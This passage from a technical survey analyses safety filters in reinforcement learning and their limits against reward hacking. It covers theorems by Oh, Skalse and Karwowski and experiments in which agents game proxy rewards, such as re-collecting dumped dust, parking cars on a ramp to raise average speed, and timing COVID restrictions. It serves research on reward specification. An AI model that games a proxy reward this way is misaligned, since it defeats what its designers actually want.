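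Aliasing can slow learning or stop it at a poor policy, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the highest achievable return is the same whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. Their proof doesn't establish how this return compares with what the machine could have achieved under the same safety specification without a filter.

### The filtered environment

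Oh and colleagues answer it with a theorem. They start from a Markov decision process with states S, actions A, transition probabilities P, reward r and discount factor γ, plus a set of failure states. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which suitable actions can keep the machine away from failure for ever. In each state s of Ω, an action is safe if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω. A filter φ takes a state and a proposal and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω:

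- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second condition makes the filter as permissive as possible. Both conditions leave open which safe action should replace an unsafe one, so projection and emergency braking both qualify. The braking guard is a perfect filter for its simple model, because it rejects an acceleration only if the robot could no longer stop afterwards.

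The filtered environment has Ω as its set of states and keeps the same actions and discount factor. Its transition probabilities and reward are

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Both depend on the action that the machine executes, whatever the learner proposed.

### The separation theorem

The theorem compares two ways of looking for a good policy. One is to search only among safe policies, meaning those that meet the hard constraint, and take the one with the highest expected return. No practical algorithm can do this directly. The other is to train an ordinary algorithm in the filtered environment and keep the filter in operation afterwards. With a perfect filter, Oh and colleagues prove three things about the second way:

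- The machine stays in Ω throughout training, whichever algorithm produces the policies.
- An algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process with fixed rules, bounded rewards and discounting also converges in the filtered environment.
- A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is, when run through the filter, within ε of the best safe policy.

The safety claim follows by induction, as in the braking proof. The filtered environment is itself a Markov decision process of the required kind, so an existing convergence proof applies with P_φ and r_φ in place of P and r.

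The best return in the filtered environment is the same as the best return from safe actions alone. Suppose that in some state braking is worth 5 points in the long run and coasting is worth 6, while accelerating is unsafe. If the learner proposes accelerating, the filter substitutes braking or coasting, so the proposal is worth 5 or 6. The best of the three proposals is therefore worth 6, the same as the better of the two safe actions. The same holds in every state, because the filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

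The full proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives. When the proposals range over all of A, the executed actions range over exactly the safe ones, so the equation for the filtered environment is the same as the one for safe policies. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same for both in every state of Ω. A policy run through the filter in the original environment gets the same return as it did in the filtered one.

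The theorem assumes that:

- Ω is not empty and every training run starts inside it;
- the transition probabilities and the reward do not change over time, and the reward is bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time;
- some technical conditions hold that make the expected values well defined.

The convergence claim also depends on the conditions of the original proof, such as shrinking learning steps and enough visits to every relevant state and action. An algorithm that met these conditions without the filter may not meet them with it.

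These assumptions exclude some systems described above. Feng and colleagues' filter changes over time, because it enlarges the envelope as measurements improve. A filter set for the weakest possible brakes rejects some safe actions. The Bellman argument still works for such a filter if the filter keeps the machine within its smaller envelope, but the optimum is then the best policy the filter allows, which may earn less than the best safe policy. The theorem also concerns the end of training. Markgraf and colleagues point out that learners with continuous states and actions rarely find an optimal policy, so equality at the optimum gives limited practical guidance.

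Hunt and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2020, by matching policies instead of comparing equations. A safe policy behaves identically with and without the filter. When the filter replaces unsafe actions at random, any policy behaves like a safe policy that takes the probability the original gave to unsafe actions and spreads it evenly over the safe ones, as in the table above. The best policy in the filtered environment is therefore the best safe policy. The theorem also covers agents that learn from camera images.

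The newer theorem improves on this in two respects. Oh and colleagues require the algorithm to converge on a whole class of environments that includes the filtered one. Hunt and colleagues assume convergence in the original environment and argue that the algorithm's guarantees survive because the algorithm is unchanged. But the filter changes the environment, and convergence in one environment doesn't ensure convergence in another. Oh and colleagues also object that the earlier work never identifies the largest safe set. Without it, "the best safe policy" can only mean the best among those that a particular monitor accepts. The new definition of a perfect filter requires a fixed substitute for each proposal, so random replacement doesn't strictly qualify. The argument still extends to it easily, because an average over safe actions is never worth more than the best of them.

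### The test in Safety Gymnasium

In a July 2026 conference paper, Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. They used a small car with two driven wheels, enclosed by a square wall. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for approaching and reaching a fixed target without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more the faster it drives around a circle and the closer it stays to the line.

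The car observes 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for a grid, so the researchers could not compute a perfect filter. Instead, they trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is and a fallback policy to steer away from danger, and built two approximate filters from them. The value filter overrides the task policy when the safety estimate falls below a threshold. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car comes safely to a near standstill.

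Two learners without a filter served as baselines. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) keeps the expected cost of violations within a budget. SAC (soft actor-critic), which also trained the filtered policies, had no safety constraint, but each run ended at the first violation. Every method used five random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
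|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | none in either task | about equal to SAC alone | highest |
| SAC with value filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | about equal to SAC alone | about equal to SAC alone |
| SAC alone | second most on Goal, most on Circle | matched by both filters | below the rollout filter |
| CPO | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower; caught up with longer training | very low; with longer training, about equal to SAC alone |

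The violations fit the theory. A filter that checks a complete escape to a standstill prevented every collision, while errors in the value network allowed some. But the violation count covers only the training of the task policies. The fallback policy had already trained in the simulator for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as a task policy. The car was also simulated, so the experiment reveals little about how well a rollout filter works when its forecasts differ from the real machine's behaviour.

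The returns support the theorem less directly. They show that filtering did not reduce performance on two tasks, but nobody knows the best safe return on either, so the experiment can't show that the learners reached it. The theorem also doesn't predict the rollout filter's lead on Circle, because it concerns only the end point of successful training. Oh and colleagues suggest that on this task the reward for speed leads an unfiltered learner to drive into the wall. The filter removes those attempts, so more of the training data come from useful driving. On Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles, filtering sped up learning much less.

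### The same guarantee for a faulty reward

The theorem requires the reward to be bounded and fixed over time, but not to measure what the designers want. If they supply a proxy reward, "the best safe policy" means the safe policy with the highest proxy return. Oh and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from the theorem without further assumptions.

Suppose the office floors hold 300 grams of dust a night. Ignoring discounting, the honest policy, which collects the dust once, earns 300 points. A policy that keeps dumping the dust and collecting it again records 20 grams a minute, so it earns 9,600 points in eight hours. Neither policy hits anything, so both are safe, and the filter passes all their actions unchanged. Their returns are therefore the same as they would be without a filter. If training comes within 100 points of the best safe return, the final policy must score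 at least 9,500, so it cannot be the honest one.

The second condition on a perfect filter, that it must pass every safe action unchanged, protects the task's performance when the reward is right but also lets every safe hack through when the reward is wrong. A filter that stopped the robot from opening its dust flap would have to reject actions that cause no collision, so it would no longer be the most permissive filter for this specification. If a filter speeds up training by removing crashes, it may also help the learner find a safe hack sooner, although the experiment did not test this because its rewards matched their tasks.

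The filter still blocks hacks that need an unsafe movement, such as ramming a bookcase to shake dust loose. But the proxy may rank the remaining safe policies in the wrong order. Whether a proxy can avoid this depends on how it relates to the true reward across those policies.

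## How much reward hacking a safety limit can remove in theory

A safety filter prevents the learner from using some policies, and the learner optimizes the proxy reward over the rest. Four policies for the office robot, with scores invented for illustration, show how much the result can vary.

| | Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean carefully | 60 | 60 | yes |
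| B | Smash a vase and sweep up the pieces | 100 | −40 | no |
| C | Dump dust and collect it again | 90 | 5 | yes |
| D | Clean fast, too close to people | 95 | 80 | no |

Fast cleaning has a high true reward because the floors end up clean and the robot touches nobody on most nights. The safety specification still forbids it because the robot could not stop in time if somebody stepped into its path.

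Suppose training always finds the available policy with the highest proxy reward. If the robot can only clean carefully or smash the vase, it smashes the vase and earns a true reward of −40. If a safety filter blocks smashing, the robot cleans carefully and earns 60, the most any safe policy can earn. If the robot can also dump its dust, the filter still protects the vase, but training selects dumping, which earns a true reward of only 5.

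One way to measure the filter's benefit is to divide the true reward it gains by the gain that the best safe policy would have brought:

share removed = (T_filter − T_free) / (T_best − T_free)

T_free is the true reward of the policy that training finds without a filter, T_filter is the true reward of the policy it finds with one, and T_best is the highest true reward of any safe policy.

| Available policies | T_free | T_filter | T_best | Share removed |
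|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −40 (B) | 60 (A) | 60 | 100% |
| A, B, C | −40 (B) | 5 (C) | 60 | 45% |
| A, C | 5 (C) | 5 (C) | 60 | 0% |
| A, C, D | 80 (D) | 5 (C) | 60 | undefined |

In the last row, fast cleaning has both the highest proxy reward and the highest true reward, so there is no reward hacking without a filter. The filter forbids fast cleaning, and dumping has the highest proxy reward of the actions that remain. True reward falls by 75 points. The safety rule itself accounts for 20 of them, since careful cleaning, the best permitted action, earns 60 instead of 80. The other 55 are lost to reward hacking that the filter introduced. Dividing −75 by −20 would give a large positive share even though true reward fell, so the measure makes sense only when T_best exceeds T_free.

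The share can also be negative. Suppose the robot could also race around the office, scattering and re-collecting a little dust. Racing is unsafe and has a proxy reward of 97 and a true reward of 20. If the only other choices are careful cleaning and dumping, the filter blocks racing and the robot switches to dumping. Its true reward falls from 20 to 5, although careful cleaning would have earned 60, so the share removed is −37.5 percent.

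Researchers can calculate the share of the loss that a filter removes only when the true reward is written down, as in a simulation where they wrote both the true reward and the proxy. In the examples, the share depends mostly on whether the proxy ranks the safe policies in the right order. If it does, a filter removes the whole loss. The proxy in the table ranks them in the wrong order, with dumping above careful cleaning.

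### Visit counts

Whether two rewards are hackable, in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, depends on the set of policies. With J(π) for the expected return of policy π, the set must contain two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Dumping and careful cleaning are such a pair. If a set of policies contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable on that set. This happens in two cases of little interest. In the first, one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy in the set earns the same return, so it never ranks one policy above another. In the second, the rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order, so the proxy is as good as the true reward. A designer would like to know whether there are other unhackable proxies that are simpler than the true reward but never rank a worse policy above a better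 one.

The answer depends on a policy's visit counts. The visit count of a state and an action is the expected number of times that the policy takes the action in that state, with later occasions discounted:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the machine is in s and takes a at step t)

The expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each reward multiplied by its visit count. With γ = 0.9, a robot that is certain to empty its bin at steps 0 and 2 has a visit count of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for that action. If the robot earns 5 points each time, emptying the bin contributes 5 × 1.81 = 9.05 points to the expected return.

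The return is therefore linear in the visit counts but not in the action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot in a hallway and two policies, "always go left" and "always go right". Averaging the policies' visit counts describes a robot that picks a direction at the start and keeps to it, while averaging their action probabilities gives a robot that chooses again at every step and wanders around the middle.

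The same paper gives the example of a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Ignoring discounting, a policy's visit counts are three numbers, the probabilities that it cleans each room. The possible policies fill a cube, and its eight corners are the deterministic policies. The true return is the sum of all three numbers, while the proxy omits the kitchen and adds only the numbers for the attic and bedroom.

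This proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of the eight corners, but it can reverse the owner's ranking of policies once the robot may choose at random. For example, cleaning the attic on half of all nights scores 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every night scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner.

### The theorem on unhackable rewards

Such reversals exist close to every point inside the cube. At the centre, for example, the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5. If the probability of cleaning the attic rises by 0.1 and that of cleaning the kitchen falls by 0.2, the proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1.

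Policies with equal true returns lie on a flat plane, and so do policies with equal proxy returns. If the two planes through a policy are tilted differently, a small step into the wedge between them raises one return and lowers the other, so the two rewards give opposite rankings of the new policy and the original. There is no wedge only when the planes coincide. The two returns then increase either in the same direction or in opposite directions, and if the directions are opposite, every ranking is reversed. Because the planes are flat, a tilt found in one small region holds everywhere.

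Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, all sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities give another policy in the set. On any set that contains an open set, however small, two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable are also equivalent. A proxy that can never mislead the designer must therefore rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does.

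*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without relying on linearity. Its proof uses the gradients of the two returns, which are the directions of policy change that raise each return fastest. If some change raises one return and lowers the other, a small step either way along it gives a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set of policies, the two gradients point the same way throughout that set. Each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions this agreement in one small region extends to all policies.

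The theorem still applies when we consider only two kinds of policies that good training produces. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and for policies that take one action with high probability in every state. Both sets contain open sets, so longer training and less randomness don't make a proxy unhackable.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show how to construct a proxy for any true reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it but never reverses a ranking. They change the true reward gradually into its negative. Every ranking is reversed by the end, so at some point two policies must tie for the first time. The reward at that point no longer distinguishes between them, but it has not reversed any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found a gap in the original proof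 that needs only a minor correction. The construction fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, because all the policies then tie at once. Even where the construction works, it starts from the true reward, which the designers of the office robot do not have.

### The theorem in a filtered environment

Skalse and colleagues conclude that engineers must limit either the possible policies or optimisation to prevent reward hacking. A safety filter does the former, so it might appear to be what they recommend.

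Theorem 1 does not apply directly to the safe policies, because they contain no open set. Oh and colleagues define a safe policy as one that gives positive probability only to safe actions. An open set that contains a policy also contains every policy close enough to it. But if the robot has even one forbidden action in one state, an arbitrarily small change to a safe policy can give that action positive probability and make the policy unsafe.

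Theorem 1 also applies in the filtered environment. The learner may propose any action there, so every policy is allowed and the set of policies contains open sets. The filtered environment is also a Markov decision process, and Theorem 1 holds for any transition probabilities. So if the filtered versions of the proxy and true rewards are both non-trivial and are not equivalent, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Running both policies through the filter in the original environment produces two safe policies with the same returns, which the proxy and true rewards therefore also rank in opposite orders.

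This argument also holds for an overcautious filter, or one without any proof, as long as the filter's rule depends only on the state and the proposal and does not change over time. Such a filter still defines a filtered environment. The separation theorem needs a perfect filter because it compares the learned policy with the best safe one, whereas Theorem 1 is only about whether any reversal exists.

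The exception is a filter that removes every choice on which the two rewards differ. Suppose the filter also prevents the robot from opening its dust flap anywhere except over the bin. If the owner cares only about how much dust leaves the floor, the grams recorded and the true reward now rank all the remaining policies in the same order, so the proxy is safe to maximise. If the owner also cares about noise and the robot can choose its suction power, the two rewards again rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

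The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, so it applies to the models behind shields but not, strictly, to a robot with continuous position and speed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partly observed environments to future work. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable, so applying it to a filtered environment means leaving out the states that no sequence of safe actions reaches. Finally, the reward must depend only on the current state and action. A reward that counts each gram of dust once meets this condition only if the state records which dust the robot has already collected.

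For a particular machine, one example can show that the proxy reward is hackable, without the theorem. The honest office robot and the dumping one are both safe, but the proxy scores the dumping robot higher, while the owner prefers the honest one. That pair is enough to make the proxy hackable with the collision filter in place, whether or not the environment is finite.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

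Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts reversals that training would never encounter. For example, suppose a dishwashing robot could in principle follow a policy that solves climate change. That policy would have a very high true reward and a low proxy reward, which makes the pair of rewards hackable, but no robot will come across it while learning to wash dishes.

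The definition also ignores how large a reversal is. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals larger than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version of this for errors in a transition model, and a similar argument for rewards shows what a filter can contribute. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most e for every state and action. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most e/(1 − γ). If one policy's return is higher by more than ε under the proxy, and the other's is higher by more than ε under the true reward, adding the two inequalities and applying this bound gives ε < e/(1 − γ).

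In a filtered environment, only errors on safe actions count towards e. Suppose the proxy is wrong by up to 5 points per step when the robot breaks things and by up to 0.1 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Without a filter, the bound allows reversals of nearly 500 points. A filter that prevents all breakage lowers this limit to 10. It does not help with the dust flap, where the proxy is badly wrong about a safe action.

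Training in a simulator adds another source of reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a simulator with slightly wrong transition probabilities can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality, even if the reward is correct. Apart from trivial and equivalent cases, any set of policies that contains an open set includes such a pair. The largest possible reversal grows with the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a probability error of at most 1 percent, a reversal can be at most 0.83 points out of a maximum return of 10 when γ = 0.9, and almost 50 points out of 100 when γ = 0.99. The paper gives a two-state example that reaches the second limit.

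### How more training turns a gain into a loss

Theorem 1 does not describe what happens during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies this using visit counts. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, as proxy reward increases, true reward typically rises for a while and then falls.

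In a finite environment, the visit counts of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces such as the cube for the house. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and training on a proxy roughly follows the path of steepest ascent. Inside the polytope, that path runs straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it turns and runs along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

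Such a turn occurs in the house example if the battery lasts for at most two rooms a night. This limit cuts one corner off the cube, leaving a new face on which the three probabilities add up to 2. Suppose the owner values the attic and the bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 3, while the proxy still gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom.

| Stage of training | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
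|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Path meets the battery limit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At first the robot uses spare battery to clean the attic and the bedroom more often, which the owner likes. Once it has no spare battery, it can gain more proxy reward only by neglecting the kitchen.

True reward can fall along the face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward (here 65 degrees) is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face (here 35 degrees). Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The angle between the proxy and the perpendicular therefore shrinks from one face to the next, which makes a fall more likely the longer training continues.

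To estimate how often this happens, the researchers generated small environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions. In each one they drew two rewards at random, took the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the second. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The drops were less severe for agents that discount the future heavily. The pattern is common in these environments, but designers do not write rewards at random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a robot's reward will produce it.

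### What a filter does to the polytope

The linear program that defines the polytope requires every visit count to be zero or more. A hard limit on actions sets the counts of the forbidden ones to zero. The remaining policies form one face of the original polytope, or the intersection of several faces. Every corner of this smaller polytope is also a corner of the original, so a hard limit creates no new policies and no new hacks. It can still make an existing hack the highest-scoring policy left, as it did with dumping when it removed fast cleaning.

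A budget on expected cost instead cuts through the middle of the polytope and can create new corners, where the best policy chooses at random. If the budget allows 0.1 collisions a night, the best policy may be to behave recklessly on one night in ten.

Restricting the polytope can also increase or reduce the agreement between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose a proxy gives a robot 3 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom. The true reward is −3 whenever the robot enters the attic, because it floods a water tank, and 1 for a clean bedroom. The angle between the two rewards is 143 degrees. If the filter forbids the attic, only the bedroom remains, and the rewards agree completely.

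Now suppose the battery lasts for one room. The owner values the attic at 4, the kitchen at 2 and the bedroom at 1. The proxy assigns 4 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. The angle between the two rewards is only 26 degrees, and a robot that maximises the proxy cleans the attic, which is the owner's first choice. If the filter forbids the attic because of a steep staircase, it removes the room on which the two rewards agreed most, and the angle rises to 63 degrees. The robot then cleans the bedroom for a true reward of 1, although the kitchen would have given 2.

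The result depends on more than the angle. In the earlier example, with a battery for two rooms and a kitchen worth 3, forbidding the attic raises the angle from 65 to 72 degrees. But the robot now has enough battery for both remaining rooms, so it can gain proxy reward without neglecting the kitchen. Training from the same starting probabilities ends with the robot cleaning the bedroom with probability 1 and the kitchen still with probability 0.5, for a true return of 2.5 instead of 2. The best safe policy would clean both rooms and earn 4, so the filter removes 25 percent of the loss.

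### Stopping early

If true reward first rises and then falls, it makes sense to stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for designers who don't know the true reward but can bound its angle to the proxy. Let θ be the largest angle they consider possible. After each training step, they divide the gain in proxy return by the distance the policy moved in visit counts, and stop before the first step for which

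gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

The length here is that of the part of the reward that can affect the ranking of policies. When the inequality holds, the return under some true reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the rule picks the policy that has the highest worst-case true return of any on the training path.

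In the house with a battery for two rooms, the proxy vector has length 1.41, so θ = 65 degrees gives a threshold of 1.28. The first stretch gains 1.41 in proxy return per unit of distance, but the stretch along the battery limit gains only 0.82, which is below the threshold. Training therefore stops at the limit, with a true return of 3. The rule guarantees nothing if θ is too small. For example, a designer who believed the angle was at most 30 degrees would set the threshold at 0.71, and training would continue to the end, where the true return is 2.

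Stopping early can reduce the true reward achieved even when θ is a correct upper bound. Suppose the owner values the attic and the bedroom at 2 each and the kitchen at 1, which puts the true reward within 20 degrees of the proxy. Stopping at the battery limit then yields 3.5, while full training would have reached 4. In the experiments with random rewards, the rule prevented the fall in true reward in every run. However, the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10 percent in environments with random transitions to 44 percent on the grids with a cliff. The losses were smaller when the angle was small, and in some runs stopping early raised the true reward by as much as 62 percent.

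Applying the rule exactly is impossible except in tiny environments because the polytope has too many corners. A robot with 100 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, policies that never choose at random. The researchers used standard training methods that roughly follow steepest ascent. They suggest estimating visit counts from sample runs, which can be resource-intensive and noisy, and estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward or from the amount of data behind a learned reward.

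Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective that isn't limited to policies along a single training path. It rewards the part of the visit counts that points in the proxy's direction and penalises the part that points elsewhere. The policy that maximises it has the best worst-case return over all true rewards within the angle. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains a policy against the worst-case reward. It uses a neural network called a discriminator to help estimate the visit counts, so its guarantees allow for estimation error.

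A designer who combines early stopping with a safety filter has to estimate θ for the safe policies only. Suppose that, in the house where the filter forbids the attic and the battery lasts for one room, training starts with a probability of 0.2 for each remaining room. The bedroom's probability rises to 0.8, where the battery runs out, and the true return reaches 1.2. After that, giving up the kitchen raises the proxy return by 0.71 per unit of distance. With the old angle of 26 degrees, the stopping threshold is 0.44, so training continues and the true return falls to 1. With the correct angle of 63 degrees, the threshold is 0.89, so training stops while the true return is still 1.2.

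## Evidence from simulations and from machines in use

In theory, a safety filter can remove all of the loss from reward hacking, remove none of it, or add to it. The effect in practice depends on the rewards that engineers write and the hacks that emerge in training. One published experiment includes both a filter and a reward hack in the same task.

### A task in which collisions pay

Hunt and colleagues built a simulated cleaning task called pointmesses, in which an agent moves around a flat area containing obstacles, a goal and small messes. It earns reward for each mess it picks up, and the episode ends when it has picked up every mess and reached the goal. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes replace it. An agent can therefore earn extra reward by hitting obstacles and picking up the new messes, much like the office robot with the vase. The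 researchers count this as incorrect behaviour.

One agent was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm. A second used the same algorithm with the guard as a safety filter. The same comparison was run in three other environments. The table gives medians over at least four training runs and counts unsafe actions throughout training.

| Environment | Final reward, no guard | Final reward, guard | Unsafe actions, no guard | Unsafe actions, guard |
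|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Finding a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the first environment, the agent gains a point for each cross it collects, loses a point for each circle it touches and receives a small penalty for every step. In cruise control, a car has to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. In the goal-finding task, the agent must reach a target, and the episode ends if it touches an obstacle. The guard reduced reward only slightly, if at all, in these tasks, and it nearly doubled the reward in cruise control.

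On pointmesses, the guard blocked the hack completely, because an agent that never hits an obstacle never creates new messes. But both agents learned the task poorly. Their rewards were slightly negative and differed little compared with the variation between runs. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that both agents struggled here and in the goal-finding task. They attribute this to episodes ending when an agent hits an obstacle, which contradicts their own description of pointmesses.

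The unguarded agent probably had not mastered the hack either. Smashing obstacles and collecting the pieces efficiently should have earned it more than the guarded agent, which couldn't do this, yet its median reward was slightly lower. Many of its 3,819 unsafe actions may have been accidental. The experiment therefore shows that a guard can block a known hack, but not that training would have found the hack or that the guarded agent cleaned well.

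Pointmesses is also a favourable case for a filter, because an agent can exploit the one known flaw in its reward only by colliding. If collisions are impossible, the number of messes collected is a fair measure of cleaning.

These results are a reason to report task scores and safety violations separately. In the 2026 lava test by Pranger and Könighofer, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward despite falling repeatedly, so its score alone would not have revealed the danger. On pointmesses, an agent with a perfect safety record scored poorly.

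### Nine faulty rewards

The hacks that a filter can't stop are easier to study without a filter. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine plausible but faulty proxy rewards for four simulators. The simulators cover highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

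A proxy reward can be faulty in three ways. It can include the right quantities with the wrong weights. It can use a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of travel time. Or it can measure the right quantity in too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto side streets.

For each proxy, the researchers trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored every policy with the true reward.

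| Simulator | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward falls? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises damage to health too little | no | no |
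| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | yes | no |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. For four of these five, beyond some network size, the policy changed to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose.

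Other ways of making the learner more capable had similar effects. In the traffic simulator, policies with finer control of acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as expected from the theory of Karwowski and colleagues. The table lists that proxy as harmless, so the count of five depends partly on how the researchers varied capability. The count also doesn't estimate how often engineers' rewards go wrong, because Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to study misspecification.

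A designer could not have spotted the bad proxies by checking whether they usually agreed with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each policy they examined, and it was positive in every environment they tested except the one where the proxy used average speed instead of commute time. Training lowered the correlation, but it often stayed high even where reward hacking occurred.

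### The car that parks on the ramp

The exception, average speed, produced the study's clearest hack. Cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they travel as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The learned policy controls a few cars, including some on the ramp. For each one, it observes the position and speed of the car and its immediate neighbours, and sets the car's acceleration.

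The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed over all cars. Small policies learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Large policies stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there, so the passengers in those cars never arrive. This raises the average speed because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, never have to make room.

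A hypothetical example shows how average speed, the proxy, can improve while the average journey gets longer. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a highway at 25 m/s and another car wants to join. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 22 m/s, and each takes about 45 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it parks on the ramp instead, the average speed is higher, at 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8 m/s. The 20 cars on the highway then take only 40 seconds each, but the parked car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends after five minutes, so the average journey takes at least 52 seconds.

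Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repeated the experiment and measured the damage from the hack. Policies trained on average speed had a median true reward of about −57,400 over five runs, where the true reward is the negative of total commute time. A policy that imitates human driving scored −2,280, and policies trained directly on the true reward scored −930. Total commute time under the hack was about 25 times as long as under the policy that imitates human driving.

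Laidlaw and colleagues also found that average speed correlated positively with the true reward when the cars drove as people do, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for their learned policies. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on a ramp, so average speed would have looked like a sensible reward in data from human traffic.

A collision filter would not prevent any of this. A car at rest satisfies the stopping condition d > v²/2B at any positive distance from the car in front, and the braking guard always allows full braking. Parking is therefore the car's safest option, as long as it slows gently enough for the driver behind.

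A proof about the filter covers every policy, so an engineer can replace a small network with a large one and keep the guarantee. Tests of the small network's behaviour on the task do not provide the same assurance about the large one. In the merging task, those tests would have shown a car that merges properly, and Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating such trends would miss the sudden shifts in behaviour.

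### Which hacks a physical limit would stop

Pan and colleagues used no safety filters, so their results don't directly show what a filter would have changed. The last column of the next table is an inference from their descriptions. For each of the five harmful proxies, the inference is based on the physical limit that an engineer would most likely prove for that system.

| Fault in the proxy reward | What the policy can gain by | Obvious physical limit | Would the limit stop it? |
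|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises lane changes too little | changing lanes too often | no collisions | only where the gap is too small |
| Uses average speed | parking on the ramp | no collisions | no |
| Measures speed only near the merge | moving the congestion elsewhere | no collisions | no |
| Ignores political cost | imposing restrictions early | hospital capacity | no |
| Ignores treatment cost | giving more insulin | a safe range of blood glucose | no |

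The obvious limit would not reliably stop any of the five. In the COVID-19 case, the larger policies hack the reward by tightening restrictions before many people fall ill. This keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so a limit on hospital use would not be triggered. The drawback is political, since the public faces strict rules while it can see few signs of infection.

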